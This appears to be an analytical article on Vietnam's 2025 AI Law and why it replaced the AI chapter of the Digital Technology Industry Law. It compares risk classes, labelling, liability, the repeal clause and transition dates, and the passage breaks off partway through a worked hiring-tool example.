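# Why Vietnam wrote a separate AI law after its Digital Technology Industry Law

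## The AI chapter in the Digital Technology Industry Law

Vietnam passed two laws covering artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025. On 14 June the National Assembly, the country's parliament, passed Law No. 71/2025/QH15 (the Digital Technology Industry Law), which covers digital products, semiconductors and digital assets and has one chapter on AI. On 10 December it passed Law No. 134/2025/QH15, the *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (the AI Law), which replaced that chapter. The vote came 22 days before the chapter was to take effect on 1 January 2026. Nguyen Manh Hung was the minister responsible for both laws, so a change of minister cannot be the reason for the replacement.

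### How Vietnam makes a law

Vietnam has one ruling party, the Communist Party. Its Politburo, a small body of senior leaders, sets the direction of policy through resolutions, and ministries draft bills to carry out that policy. The government sends each bill to the National Assembly with a government submission, a formal document explaining the bill and the reasons for it. The Assembly's Standing Committee, a permanent body that works between sessions, reviews the bill before the full Assembly debates it. A specialist committee also examines the bill and may rewrite parts of it after the first debate, before the deputies vote.

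A bill normally enters this process only after the Standing Committee puts it on the legislative programme, the official list of bills that the Assembly will consider in a given year.

In practice, ministries also help write the Party resolutions they later carry out. Huynh Thanh Dat, then science minister, told a conference on 30 December 2024 that the science and information ministries had worked with two Party offices to prepare Resolution 57 for the Politburo (VnExpress, 2024). The resolution, dated 22 December 2024, concerns science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. By then the two ministries were also planning to merge.

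### A law to build an industry

The Ministry of Information and Communications began drafting the Digital Technology Industry Law to turn Party policy on the sector into statute and to carry over the usable parts of the 2006 Information Technology Law, according to *Thúc đẩy phát triển công nghiệp công nghệ số tại Việt Nam* in the magazine Điện tử và Ứng dụng. Hung, who then headed the ministry, said the bill would help Vietnamese firms move from processing and assembly to "innovation, design, production, and mastery of core technologies", as quoted by VCCI (2024), the national chamber of commerce. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) likewise summarized the finished law's aims as innovation, support for technology companies and competitiveness.

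The National Assembly's *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) supports AI with investment incentives, public funding and tax relief. Article 4 commits the state to its "highest preferential policies" for AI. Firms that develop AI systems or build AI data centres qualify for investment incentives under Article 28, and the data centres can also receive direct support from local budgets for construction and equipment. Under Article 18, local authorities pay part of the cost of hiring and training skilled staff for AI projects. Article 49 exempts highly qualified people who work on such projects from personal income tax on that income for five years.

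The start dates follow the same priority. The articles on funding, investment incentives and start-ups (11, 28 and 29) took effect on 1 July 2025, just over two weeks after the vote. The rest of the law, including the AI chapter, took effect on 1 January 2026. An AI developer could therefore claim the main incentives six months before the first AI-specific duty applied.

The Digital Technology Industry Law applies to domestic and foreign organisations and individuals that take part in the industry in Vietnam, but excludes activities that serve only defence, security or the protection of state secrets. Its scope article lists AI alongside semiconductors and digital assets. The corresponding article in the AI Law (*Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2025) covers only the research, development, provision, deployment and use of AI.

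### How AI entered the bill

AI had its own chapter by August 2024, in the fourth draft of the bill, *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2024), which the ministry sent to the government. According to Điện tử và Ứng dụng's *Dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, the stated aim was to encourage the development and use of AI while reducing its risks.

That draft had four articles on AI (60 to 63), which were in one respect stricter than the chapter the Assembly finally passed. They listed eight duties for developers, including assessing safety risks before supplying a system, keeping logs of its development, checking it regularly for security holes, and setting up monitoring and technical audits. Providers shared six of these duties and also had to set up a channel for users' requests. Every digital product that an AI system created had to carry a label.

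The same draft treated risk more crudely. It had a single high-risk category, whose definition mixed possible harm to health, safety or legal rights with measures of scale (wide impact, many users, a large amount of computation in training). The definition did not make clear whether a system had to meet all of these criteria or only some.

The government submitted its version to the Assembly on 25 September 2024, and Hung presented it to the Standing Committee at its 38th session. Le Quang Huy, head of the Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment, relayed the view that the AI provisions were basically reasonable but needed more on limiting risk, including ethical principles. SGGP's *Vietnam to legalize regulations on artificial intelligence* reported that others wanted more help for the industry. They proposed that companies with AI research projects get access to state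 agencies' data, and that the law regulate how much those agencies use AI from domestic firms, to create a market for it. The enacted chapter includes a phrase on ethical values but does not mention state data.

The bill had eight chapters and 73 articles when it reached the full Assembly that autumn. In November, some deputies called for a separate AI law, but the AI chapter stayed in the bill.

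Responsibility for the bill then moved to a merged ministry. VnExpress reported that on 18 February 2025 the Assembly approved Hung's move from information minister to minister of science and technology. On 1 March the two ministries merged as the Ministry of Science and Technology, which later drafted the AI Law. According to VietNamNet (2025), the merged ministry took over the digital industry, with some 74,000 companies, while network security went to the Ministry of Public Security and press and publishing went to the culture ministry. Since Hung and the digital-industry portfolio moved together, it is hard to see the second law as one ministry correcting another's work. The merger did put the same ministry in charge of both the industry bill and national research policy, which may have made a broader AI law easier to prepare.

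The Assembly's science committee meanwhile revised the text. Its March 2025 comparison, *Bảng so sánh dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, shows the government's bill and the committee's version side by side. The government's bill had provisions on AI but did not mention it in the scope article. The committee added AI to that article, along with semiconductors and digital assets, and named the merged ministry as the one in charge. The committee's version still defined AI by its likeness to human intelligence, which the final law did not. The Assembly passed the law at its ninth session, almost nine months after the government submitted the bill.

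### The five articles on AI

The AI chapter of the enacted *Law on Digital Technology Industry* is Chapter IV, which consists of Articles 41 to 45. Article 3(9), outside that chapter, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptability and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is close to the definition in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Vietnamese drafters fitted AI into a law about products and the firms that make them by adding a sentence that classes AI systems as digital technology products combining hardware, software and data.

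**Article 41** lists seven principles. AI should:

- serve human prosperity, without discrimination and with respect for ethical values and rights;
- be transparent, accountable and explainable, and stay within human control;
- be secure against cyber threats;
- comply with data and personal-data law;
- rest on algorithms and models that people are able to control;
- have its risks under control throughout its life cycle;
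- comply with consumer law.

Three of the seven principles mostly refer to security or to duties that other laws already impose. Each minister is to give guidance on the principles for his or her sector.

Under Article 42, the Ministry of Science and Technology prepares a national strategy for AI research, development and application, with yearly plans, and the prime minister issues it. Companies have no duties under this article.

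Article 43 classifies AI systems, and the rest of the chapter depends on this classification. It separates two ideas that the August 2024 draft had combined. A *high-risk* system may, in certain uses, seriously harm health, rights, public interests or social order. A system *with significant impacts* is a multi-purpose system with many users, many parameters (numerical values a model learns in training) and a large volume of data. A large chatbot could therefore fall into the second category without being shown to be dangerous.

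Three kinds of system are exempt from the high-risk category: those that perform specific tasks of limited impact, those that help people optimise the results of their work, and those that check finished human work for errors without replacing human decisions. The second exemption could be very wide, because software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor or a credit decision to a bank employee also helps a person work better. Unlike the third, it has no condition about replacing human decisions. The EU's law has comparable exemptions but, unlike the AI chapter, it also lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

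For both categories, Article 43 lists the subjects that the requirements will cover: technical matters, transparency, data governance, supervision and inspection, cybersecurity, and "other necessary requirements". The government was to set the requirements themselves, sector by sector, in an implementing decree, a regulation that supplies the detail a law leaves open. The instruction to the government covers only these requirements. The August 2024 draft had also told the government to set the criteria and procedure for identifying high-risk systems, but the enacted chapter does not. It also gives no figure for how many users or parameters count as "large". The government could perhaps have settled both points in its decree anyway, but a company reading the law in June 2025 had no firm way to tell which category its product belonged to.

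**Article 44** requires AI systems that interact directly with people to notify them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is already clear. AI-created products must carry a mark that people or machines can recognise, but only if they are on a list that the minister of science and technology issues. The 2024 draft had required labels on all AI-created products. The minister also inspects compliance with both rules.

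**Article 45** divides the duties among three kinds of actor:

| Actor | Principles (Art. 41) | Notices and marks (Art. 44) | Requirements for high-risk and significant-impact systems (Art. 43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: researches and develops AI systems | All | No | No |
| Provider: puts systems on the market under its own brand | All | Yes | Yes |
| Implementer: has the authority to manage a system | All except control of algorithms and models | No | Yes |

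The law places the lightest burden on developers. A firm that builds a high-risk model but leaves the selling to others only has to follow the general principles. The law drops the eight developer duties in the August 2024 draft, along with the safety assessment before supply. The government's decree could have restored some of their content, such as monitoring and data quality, but as duties for providers and implementers.

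The law also regulates AI outside this chapter. Article 12 bans the use or supply of AI systems to harm national security, public order, human rights or "fine customs and traditions". Article 34 puts high-risk and significant-impact systems into a national industry database, and Article 35 requires organisations in the industry to update their information there every quarter. This would have given officials something like a register, although the law has no procedure for providers to classify a system before entering it.

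The notice to users was the only specific duty in the AI chapter that could have worked on 1 January 2026 without further rules. The marking duty depended on the minister's list, and the requirements for the two special categories depended on the government's decree. The chapter sets no penalties of its own and does not require anyone to report accidents or have high-risk systems checked before sale.

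## The case for a separate law and the doubts about it

Deputies criticised the industry bill's AI provisions a year before the AI Law passed. When the Assembly discussed the bill in groups on 23 November 2024, Pham Trong Nghia, a deputy for Lang Son province, called the provisions necessary and progressive but objected that they mainly promoted AI and dealt with risk in general, weak terms. Nghia argued that the market would drive AI forward anyway, so the state should concentrate on control. Le Thi Thanh Lam, a deputy for Hau Giang, objected that the bill didn't specify how much impact or computation made a system high-risk. Lam wanted the category to cover only the most advanced systems and to follow international standards.

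The newspaper Lao Động's report on the debate does not quote either deputy asking for a separate law. Le Quang Huy, head of the science committee, relayed that proposal without saying who had made it. The committee itself thought Vietnam needed a legal basis for AI at once, which in 2024 was a reason to keep AI in the industry bill. A year later, the government cited urgency as a reason to take AI out of the bill.

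The enacted chapter did little to address these objections. Others also wanted more legislation. In early 2025, Phan Trung Ly, a former head of the Assembly's Law Committee, wrote in *Pháp luật về trí tuệ nhân tạo ở Việt Nam* that improving AI policy and law was urgent.

### The official case

The government formally stated its reasons in *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a 19-page submission (No. 1039/TTr-CP) dated 7 November 2025. Ministers and Assembly leaders repeated its main arguments over the following weeks.

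The first argument for the law was that it would carry out party policy. After the vote, Minister Nguyen Manh Hung called it an "urgent requirement" for turning the Politburo's resolutions into statute, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025). In Resolution 57, published as *Đột phá phát triển khoa học, công nghệ, đổi mới sáng tạo* (2024), the Politburo aimed to put Vietnam among Southeast Asia's top three countries in AI research and development by 2030. It reserved at least 15% of the state's science budget for research on strategic technologies. It also called institutions, including the legal system, the precondition for progress and said they should develop ahead of other areas. VietnamPlus' *Bill lays legal groundwork for responsible AI development* reported that Deputy To Ai Vang of Can Tho cited the top-three target in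 support of the AI bill.

The resolution explains why AI legislation was a priority, but not why it had to be separate. The Politburo's list of laws in urgent need of revision covers science, investment, procurement, the budget, intellectual property and tax, but does not mention an AI law. In January 2025 the Assembly's chairman, Tran Thanh Man, said that the industry bill also had to align with Resolution 57, according to VietNamNet's *Draft law aims to establish legal framework for VN digital technology industry*. The Assembly therefore already had the resolution when it passed the AI chapter.

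A second argument was that existing law had gaps. Vietnam Law Magazine's *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence* reported that, according to the bill's drafters, current legislation did not fully cover the questions of governance, ethics and safety that AI raised. *The Law on Artificial Intelligence must ensure four key pillars* (2025), published in the drafting ministry's journal, VJST, gives more detail. In its submission, the government pointed to deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), which people can use for fraud, defamation and false news. It also mentioned autonomous weapons and warned that regulatory gaps widen because lawmaking lags behind technology.

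The weapons example is weak because Article 1 of the enacted AI Law excludes AI activities that serve only defence, security or cryptography. Deepfakes are a better example, because the Digital Technology Industry Law dealt with them only through its general ban on harmful uses and its limited marking rule. The November draft of the AI Law added a category of "unacceptable-risk" systems, which nobody could develop or use in Vietnam. These included systems that use simulated people or events to deceive and cause serious harm, and those that exploit vulnerable groups.

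Chairman Man came closest to explaining why the industry law's chapter on AI was not enough. On 17 November 2025 he acknowledged the chapter but told the Standing Committee that Vietnam still needed a comprehensive framework for the research, development, deployment and use of AI, and for a whole AI "ecosystem". Vietnam Law Magazine does not report him naming a particular defect in the chapter.

By that standard the chapter was thin, though it touched on each stage. The science committee, now under Nguyen Thanh Hai, also found gaps in the government's bill. The bill had no provisions on the use of AI in research, and the committee asked for rules on internal testing because a high-risk system can cause serious incidents before it reaches the market. It also found the bill's boundaries with the industry law, the Data Law and the science law unclear. VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence*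 (2025) records that the committee still backed a separate law because it wanted one coherent system of management and easier mutual recognition of technologies with other countries.

Officials also presented the law as support for innovation. Ho Duc Thang, who heads the ministry's digital technology institute, said its main aim was to create a safe and transparent legal setting for innovation, not to tighten management (Bảo Bình, 2025, *Vietnam's Law on AI expected to be issued*). Hung later told VietNamNet that the law governs uses of AI and their risks rather than the models themselves, because models change too fast.

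Innovation is a weak reason for replacing the chapter, because the industry law already had generous incentives for AI. The innovation argument works only if vague rules were holding companies back, and there is some evidence that they were. Yoo and Dinh reported in *Facing economic challenges, Vietnam takes different approach in AI law* (July 2025) that the industry law left many details undefined and that this worried global technology companies.

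Hung listed digital sovereignty, broadly the state's control over the country's data and digital infrastructure, among the bill's aims. Man wanted the law to match global standards while protecting sovereignty over national data. On sovereignty, the new bill went well beyond the chapter. *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control* (Yoo and Dinh, 2025) reports that the October draft required every foreign AI provider to have a legal representative in Vietnam and tightened state control over data and infrastructure. The experts Yoo and Dinh consulted warned that such provisions could deter foreign investment and slow innovation. Two of the official aims therefore partly conflicted, and officials gave little indication of which should take priority.

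The last argument was about international standing. Thang said that Vietnam would become one of the first countries with a specialised AI law, alongside the EU, South Korea and Japan. Those three laws are quite different. The EU's AI Act bans some uses and places heavy duties on high-risk ones. South Korea's law, passed in December 2024, combines lighter duties for "high-impact" AI with support for industry. Japan's law of May 2025 mainly promotes AI and has no penalties. According to Vietnam Investment Review, the Vietnamese drafters drew on the EU and South Korea for safeguards against key risks, and their development policies resemble Japan's.

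Vietnam already had some claim to this distinction. In July 2025, Yoo and Dinh counted it among the few jurisdictions with AI-specific legislation, based on the industry law alone. If a promotional law like Japan's qualifies a country for the group, the industry law's AI chapter and incentives nearly qualified Vietnam too. A law with AI in its title is easier to present abroad, which may have mattered to officials, but the title alone does not protect anyone or help a company.

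### What outside lawyers infer

Foreign and international law firms have mostly written about the EU's influence on the law. In Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations*, Huu Tuan Nguyen and Alex Do compared the draft with the EU's AI Act, covering its four risk levels, its duties for general-purpose models and its division of responsibility between providers and deployers. After the law passed, Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* described many of the law's concepts as taken from the European act.

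This is good evidence of where the content came from, but much weaker evidence of why the government wanted a separate law, since the drafters could have copied the EU's risk levels into an amended chapter of the Digital Technology Industry Law. Officials acknowledged borrowing selectively and spoke of harmony with global standards, which is a more modest aim than following the EU. Baker McKenzie inferred from how quickly the ministry moved that the government felt an urgent need to consolidate its AI rules.

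### The case for keeping the chapter

There is a serious case for keeping the AI chapter and dropping the new bill. Several people made parts of it, but no named deputy, business group or law firm appears to have publicly asked the Assembly to do so.

The government decided in late August 2025 to replace the chapter, about ten weeks after the Assembly had passed it. The chapter was not yet in force, so nobody could know which provisions would work. The government could have cleared up much of the vagueness in an implementing decree, and the Assembly could have fixed the rest by amending a few articles. Replacing the whole chapter within six months also gives companies a reason not to prepare early for the next Vietnamese law, which might not last either.

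Tran Vu Ha Minh, chief adviser on responsible AI at the Vietnamese company FPT Software, made points that support this argument in *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), a set of comments for a workshop on the bill. Tran thought that AI research and deployment in Vietnam were slow compared with the rest of the region, and that too few people understood both algorithms and regulation. Tran wrote that even advanced countries find it hard to apply the EU's act or international standards straight away. Amazon Web Services estimated that nearly 170,000 Vietnamese firms, about 18% of the total, had adopted AI, and firms new to it often start with a chatbot. Tran wanted these firms to have practical guidelines, templates and supervised trials, with Singapore's AI Verify testing framework as a possible model.

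The government could have provided most of that without a new law. But Trần also saw Vietnam's early stage as an opportunity to set high standards from the start, and asked for a transition period of perhaps 12 to 18 months rather than for the bill to be withdrawn.

Operators of digital platforms also worried about unsettled rules, though in connection with a different bill, the planned Digital Transformation Law. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft Digital Transformation Law proposes far-reaching paradigm for digital platforms* reports that they feared it would complicate a legal system that had only just acquired new AI and data rules. Keeping up with new bills takes repeated work. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, filed four sets of comments in under eighteen months. It commented on the industry bill in September 2024 and April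 2025, on the AI bill in October 2025 and on the AI Law's draft decree in February 2026 (BSA, 2026). A small Vietnamese developer probably cannot keep up with consultations the way a large association can.

Individual provisions changed quickly too. The draft of 29 September required the government to specify how providers should label AI content, but the draft of 10 October dropped this requirement. In its comments, *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), the local law firm Lexcomm Vietnam asked whether providers should now choose their own method or wait for guidance. Lexcomm also found the planned bans vague. For instance, the draft prohibited "social credit scoring", a term that Vietnamese law did not define.

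#### Would a decree have been enough?

A decree could have supplied the requirements for high-risk systems and perhaps the missing thresholds. It would have been a doubtful basis for new prohibitions, because Article 14 of Vietnam's constitution allows restrictions on people's rights only by law. The October draft also gave people affected by a high-risk system's decision the right to ask for a reasonable explanation, and that right is more secure in a statute than in a decree. The chapter's lack of penalties is a weaker reason for a separate law, because, as Baker McKenzie pointed out, the government would also need a separate decree on sanctions to enforce fines under the AI Law.

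A June 2025 draft of the industry law gave the government up to two years after the law took effect to issue its rules, on the ground that areas such as AI and digital assets were still untried in practice. Chairman Man objected that passing the law without guidance would make no difference, as Phạm reported in *National Assembly Chairman*. That is a fair criticism of relying on decrees, but the AI Law also left companies waiting for them, since Man described it as a framework law whose details the government would supply. In February 2026, less than three weeks before the AI Law took effect, BSA complained that companies had been given six days, including a weekend, to comment on the draft decree. In May industry associations were still asking the prime minister for changes, according to BSA's *Vietnam* (2026).

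#### Would an amendment have been enough?

Amending the existing law is the harder alternative for the government to dismiss. The Assembly could have added bans, risk levels and duties to report incidents to the existing chapter, and all of them would have had the force of law. Officials answered this indirectly. Man wanted a "comprehensive" framework, and the science committee wanted a unified one. Their position has some merit, because a hospital or bank that uses AI would not naturally look for its duties in a law about the digital technology industry, even though the chapter did apply to implementers.

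But the AI Law may not keep the rules together for long. Some participants in the November review suggested that it should be a foundation and that each specialised law should have its own chapter on AI, which would spread the rules across many statutes again. The committee also thought it foreseeable that the AI Law would itself soon need amending. Man answered such doubts by saying that Vietnam should "build, review, upgrade, and learn as we go". That is a reasonable way to regulate a fast-changing technology, but the same argument could support keeping the AI chapter in the Digital Technology Industry Law and improving it.

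#### Did replacement unsettle companies?

Replacing the AI chapter of the Digital Technology Industry Law probably disrupted companies less than one would expect, because the chapter gave them few detailed requirements to prepare for. Its vagueness was already worrying some of them. The European business association EuroCham welcomed the new draft's comprehensive scope, and Tran Van Tri, director of the legal information service LuatVietnam, called the framework necessary in *Góp ý Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025). Song Hà's *Vietnam's AI law* (2025) quotes Dau Anh Tuan of the national chamber of commerce warning that "legal rigidity will stifle creativity", but he wanted a more flexible law, with ways to test and update it. Businesses complained mainly about the burden and the timetable. In October, BSA's *Vietnam* (2025) asked for more time for consultation and an adequate transition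 once the implementing rules were issued.

### The two points in dispute

The value of a separate law depends on how much it contains that the industry law's AI chapter lacked and a decree could not have supplied. New bans and new rights count in its favour. Incentives that the industry law already gave and principles that are only restated count for much less. Even many additions would show only that Vietnam needed new legislation, not that it needed a separate law. The case for a separate law rests on the claim that people can find and apply the rules more easily in one place, and whether they can depends on how clearly the drafters divided it from the industry law.

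The best argument for haste is that by acting before 1 January 2026, when the AI chapter of the Digital Technology Industry Law was due to take effect, the Assembly could spare companies from preparing for one set of rules and then another. The ministry's September draft of the AI Law had the same start date. The Assembly could also have spared companies this by postponing the chapter, which would have left more time to write the replacement.

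The deepfakes and fraud that the government described were real problems, but they do not show that the law had to be passed so quickly. According to Baker McKenzie, the September draft would have applied the prohibitions only from January 2027 and the full duties for high-risk systems only from July 2027, so a few more months of drafting need not have delayed either date. By comparison, the EU took about three years from the first proposal to adoption. South Korea gave companies about a year between passing its law and applying it, while Vietnam gave them less than three months.

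## What the AI Law kept, added and repealed

Before the vote, Minister Nguyen Manh Hung said the AI bill both inherited and abolished the AI provisions of the Digital Technology Industry Law and filled the gaps in them, according to VietnamPlus' *Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence hoped to create enough space for AI*. In other words, the drafters restated the rules they wanted to keep and repealed the old text. The bill had 36 articles at that point, and the version the Assembly passed had 35, compared with five in the earlier law's AI chapter.

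Hung's account is mostly accurate, but it omits a few things that the AI Law dropped entirely. In the table below, "carried over" means the substance stayed the same, "changed" means both laws cover the subject but treat it differently, and "new" means the industry law had nothing specific to AI on the subject.

| Subject | Digital Technology Industry Law | AI Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Art. 3(9): machine-based, infers outputs from inputs; classed as a digital technology product | Art. 3(2): almost the same, without the product classification | Carried over |
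| Scope | Arts. 1–2: people and organisations involved in the digital technology industry | Arts. 1–2: those who research, develop, provide, deploy or use AI in Vietnam | Changed |
| Actors with duties | Art. 45: developer, provider, implementer | Arts. 3, 12, 14, 15: developer, provider, deployer, user | Changed |
| Risk classes | Art. 43: high-risk; significant impacts | Art. 9: high, medium, low | Changed |
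| Checks before launch | None | Arts. 10, 13: classification, notification, conformity assessment | New |
| Prohibited acts | Art. 12(6): one general ban | Art. 7: six groups of acts | Changed |
| Labelling | Art. 44: notice to users; marks on listed products | Art. 11: notice to users; marks on all AI audio, images and video; labels on realistic imitations | Changed |
| Incident handling | None | Art. 12: repair, suspension or recall, and reporting | New |
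| Liability and penalties | None specific to AI | Art. 29: compensation, administrative and criminal penalties | New |
| Testing under relaxed rules | Arts. 4(3), 8: for digital products in general | Art. 21: test results can reduce a company's duties | Changed |
| Funding | Arts. 11, 18, 28, 29: budget support and incentives | Arts. 20, 22, 25: refers to existing incentives; adds a national AI fund and vouchers | Carried over, with a new fund |
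| Infrastructure | Art. 21: shared laboratories and data centres | Arts. 16–17: national AI infrastructure and databases | Mostly new |
| Supervising authority | Art. 5(2): Ministry of Science and Technology, under the government | Art. 30(2): the same | Carried over |

### The main additions

The largest addition is a procedure that companies must follow before launching a system. Under Article 10, the provider classifies its own system by risk. If the risk is medium or high, the provider prepares a file explaining the classification and notifies the ministry through a national online portal. A provider that cannot determine the risk level may ask the ministry for guidance.

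A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements in Article 14. That article requires providers to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical files and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene. Providers can do the assessment themselves unless the prime minister has listed that type of system as needing outside certification. A decree under the AI chapter could have supplied much of Article 14. It probably could not have supplied the rule in Article 13 that a system may not enter use without passing the assessment, because that rule restricts business more directly.

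Article 12 of the AI Law fills a clearer gap in the Digital Technology Industry Law's AI chapter by setting out what must happen after a serious incident. Developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must record and report the incident. Officials may themselves order a suspension or recall. The article also gives developers a specific duty, which the earlier chapter did not.

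Under the law, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate anyone it harms, even if everyone has followed the rules. The exceptions are damage that the victim caused entirely and on purpose, and force majeure or emergencies. According to the Vietnamese text from the National Assembly (Quốc hội), the deployer can recover the money from the provider or developer if the parties have agreed on this. A hospital or shop that buys AI software without such an agreement may have to bear the whole cost.

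The October draft (National Assembly of Vietnam, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2025) put this liability on both the provider and the deployer but let them avoid it by proving they had managed the risks properly. It also required them to have insurance or a similar guarantee, which the final law only encourages.

The list of bans adds less than its length suggests, because using AI to commit acts that the law already prohibits was illegal anyway, as was processing data in breach of data law. The more useful additions cover deliberate and systematic deception with simulated people or events, exploitation of vulnerable groups, and interference with human oversight. The October draft banned "social credit scoring" without defining it, but the enacted list leaves that ban out.

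Labelling no longer depends on a ministerial list, as it did under the chapter. Providers must put machine-readable marks on all audio, images and video their systems generate. Deployers must visibly label imitations of real people or events. They must also tell the public when other AI content, including text, could mislead people about its authenticity.

The AI Law also adds public support. Article 22 sets up a National AI Development Fund outside the state budget, and the fund may accept the risk that projects fail. Article 25 offers small companies and start-ups help with the cost of conformity assessments, vouchers for computing power, and free templates and self-assessment tools.

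The state will also build shared computing capacity and language models for Vietnamese and minority languages. Important AI systems in essential sectors "shall be deployed on the national artificial intelligence infrastructure" if the prime minister lists them, according to the translation in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)* (2026). That infrastructure includes facilities built by companies, so the rule doesn't necessarily require a hospital to use government servers.

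### What the Assembly dropped

The AI Law has no equivalent of the AI chapter's category for large multi-purpose systems, so size alone no longer brings a system under special requirements. The number of users and the scale of a system's effects are now among the criteria for classifying any system, and a large chatbot may well count as medium-risk because people could mistake it for a person. The October draft had defined general-purpose models and the "systemic risk" they might pose, but the enacted law mentions such models mainly as something for the state to develop.

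The three exemptions from the high-risk category have also gone, including the broad one for systems that help people optimise their work.

The enacted law also dropped the October draft's right to an explanation of high-risk decisions, including the data behind them. It instead requires providers and deployers to give users and affected people general information about what a system does, how it operates and what its risks are. In *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence*, Nong criticises the law for giving people no right to receive an explanation, object to automated decisions or have a person review them.

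The final law is less strict with foreign companies than the October draft, which required every foreign provider to have a legal representative in Vietnam. Under Article 14(6), only foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point there, and only those whose systems require outside certification need a commercial presence or authorised representative.

### How much depends on later rules

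The Assembly left details to the government in 18 of the AI Law's 35 articles. These details include how to classify risk, what a notification must contain, how to label content, how to assess high-risk systems and what the administrative penalties are. The prime minister issues the list of high-risk systems, and the minister of science and technology issues an ethics framework, which the law encourages organisations to apply.

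The AI chapter had far fewer such instructions, but one of them covered all the specific requirements for high-risk systems. The AI Law leaves more subjects to later rules than the chapter did, but it sets out companies' main duties in the statute itself.

Deciding who has those duties is still difficult. Nong points out that the law has three risk levels but no specific criteria for telling which systems belong in each. Deputy Le Thi Thanh Lam made almost the same complaint about the industry bill in November 2024. Article 9 of the AI law lists factors such as the effect on human rights and the sector of use, but it gives no thresholds and names no high-risk uses. The new law mostly improves the procedure, by requiring the provider to decide the risk level and allowing the ministry to correct it.

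### The repeal clause

The October draft would have repealed all "provisions on artificial intelligence" in the Digital Technology Industry Law. That wording could have caused trouble, because the industry law's tax breaks and subsidies for AI projects are also provisions on AI. The enacted clause, Article 33, names each provision. In the English text on the government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full list is:

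- "Clause 9 of Article 3", the definition of an AI system;
- "Clause 7 of Article 4", the policy of promoting AI and giving it the state's "highest preferential policies";
- "Clause 6 of Article 12", the general ban on harmful uses of AI;
- "Point d of Clause 2 of Article 34", the entry for AI systems and marked AI products in the industry database;
- "Chapter IV", all five articles of the AI chapter.

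The English text cites the wrong point of Article 34. It says the Assembly repealed point *d*, which concerns special zones for technology companies, but the Vietnamese text says point *đ*, a separate letter that follows *d* in the Vietnamese alphabet.

Article 33 does not change the concrete incentives: the local support for hiring and training in Article 18(3); the investment incentives, subsidies and customs priority in Article 28; and the income tax exemption in Article 49(3).

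The AI Law did not change these, though later tax or investment laws may. It repealed the general promise in Article 4(7), but its own Article 20 restores that promise in a new form, giving AI companies the highest incentives available under several other laws, including the law on the digital technology industry.

The industry law's scope article still mentions AI, and its incentive provisions still refer to "AI systems", although the law no longer defines the term. Officials will presumably use the AI Law's definition, which is close enough to the old one to cause few problems.

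The division has already confused at least one law firm. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (30 March 2026) told clients that the industry law's AI provisions continue to apply alongside the new law. The incentives do still apply, but Article 33 had repealed the AI chapter four weeks earlier.

### Which rules applied when

Under the October draft, the AI Law would have taken effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as the industry law's AI chapter, and would have replaced the chapter before anyone had to follow it. The enacted law, including its clause repealing the chapter, took effect on 1 March. It did not postpone the chapter's start date, which Article 50 of the industry law had set as 1 January. The chapter was therefore in force for 59 days, from 1 January to 28 February 2026.

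It had little practical effect in those two months because the notice to users was its only specific duty that applied without further rules. VietNamNet's *Vietnam mandates AI-generated content labels starting in 2026* said that AI-generated products would have to carry marks from 1 January, but that duty covered only products on the minister's list.

For most companies, the final timing was stricter than the draft's despite the later start, because the Assembly also removed the draft's gradual timetable.

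| | October 2025 draft | Enacted AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the law | 1 January 2026 | 1 March 2026 |
| Prohibited acts | 12 months after the start | From the start |
| Duties for new high-risk systems | Fully in force 18 months after the start | From the start |
| Systems already in use | High-risk systems: 24 months from when the risk rules take effect | 12 months from the start; 18 months in healthcare, education and finance |

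The draft would have applied the full duties to new high-risk systems only from July 2027, but the enacted law applies them from 1 March 2026, sixteen months earlier. Systems in use before that date have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in the three listed sectors. The draft could have given existing high-risk systems until July 2029, if officials had counted the 24 months from the start of the high-risk duties.

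Nong considers the 12 to 18 months enough for existing systems to adapt. That may be so, but companies with new products have no transition period.

The transition also appears to leave a gap in the duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The old duty ended on 1 March 2026 along with the AI chapter. The AI Law has the same duty, but on a literal reading it gives operators of existing systems 12 or 18 months to comply. A chatbot that had to identify itself in February 2026 may therefore not have been required to do so by either law in April. The authorities can still suspend an existing system that risks serious harm.

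### A hiring tool before and after 1 March

Suppose a Vietnamese software company sells, under its own brand, a tool that interviews job applicants by chatbot and ranks them. A retailer uses it to hire shop staff.

In January 2026 the software company was both developer and provider under the AI chapter, and the retailer was the implementer. The company had to ensure that the chatbot told applicants they were dealing with AI, unless this was already clear. Both firms had to follow principles such as non-discrimination and explainability. It was hard to say whether the tool was high-risk. An unfair rejection can seriously harm someone's interests, but the company could have argued that its tool only helped recruiters optimise their work and was therefore exempt. Even if the tool was high-risk, the specific requirements would have come from a decree. The chapter did not require the company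 to assess the tool before selling it or to report it if it went wrong.

If the company launches the same tool after 1 March 2026, it first has to classify it. Nong lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, although the statute itself does not, so the company needs to check the prime minister's list and the government's criteria. Assuming the tool is high-risk, the company must:

1. prepare the classification file and notify the ministry;
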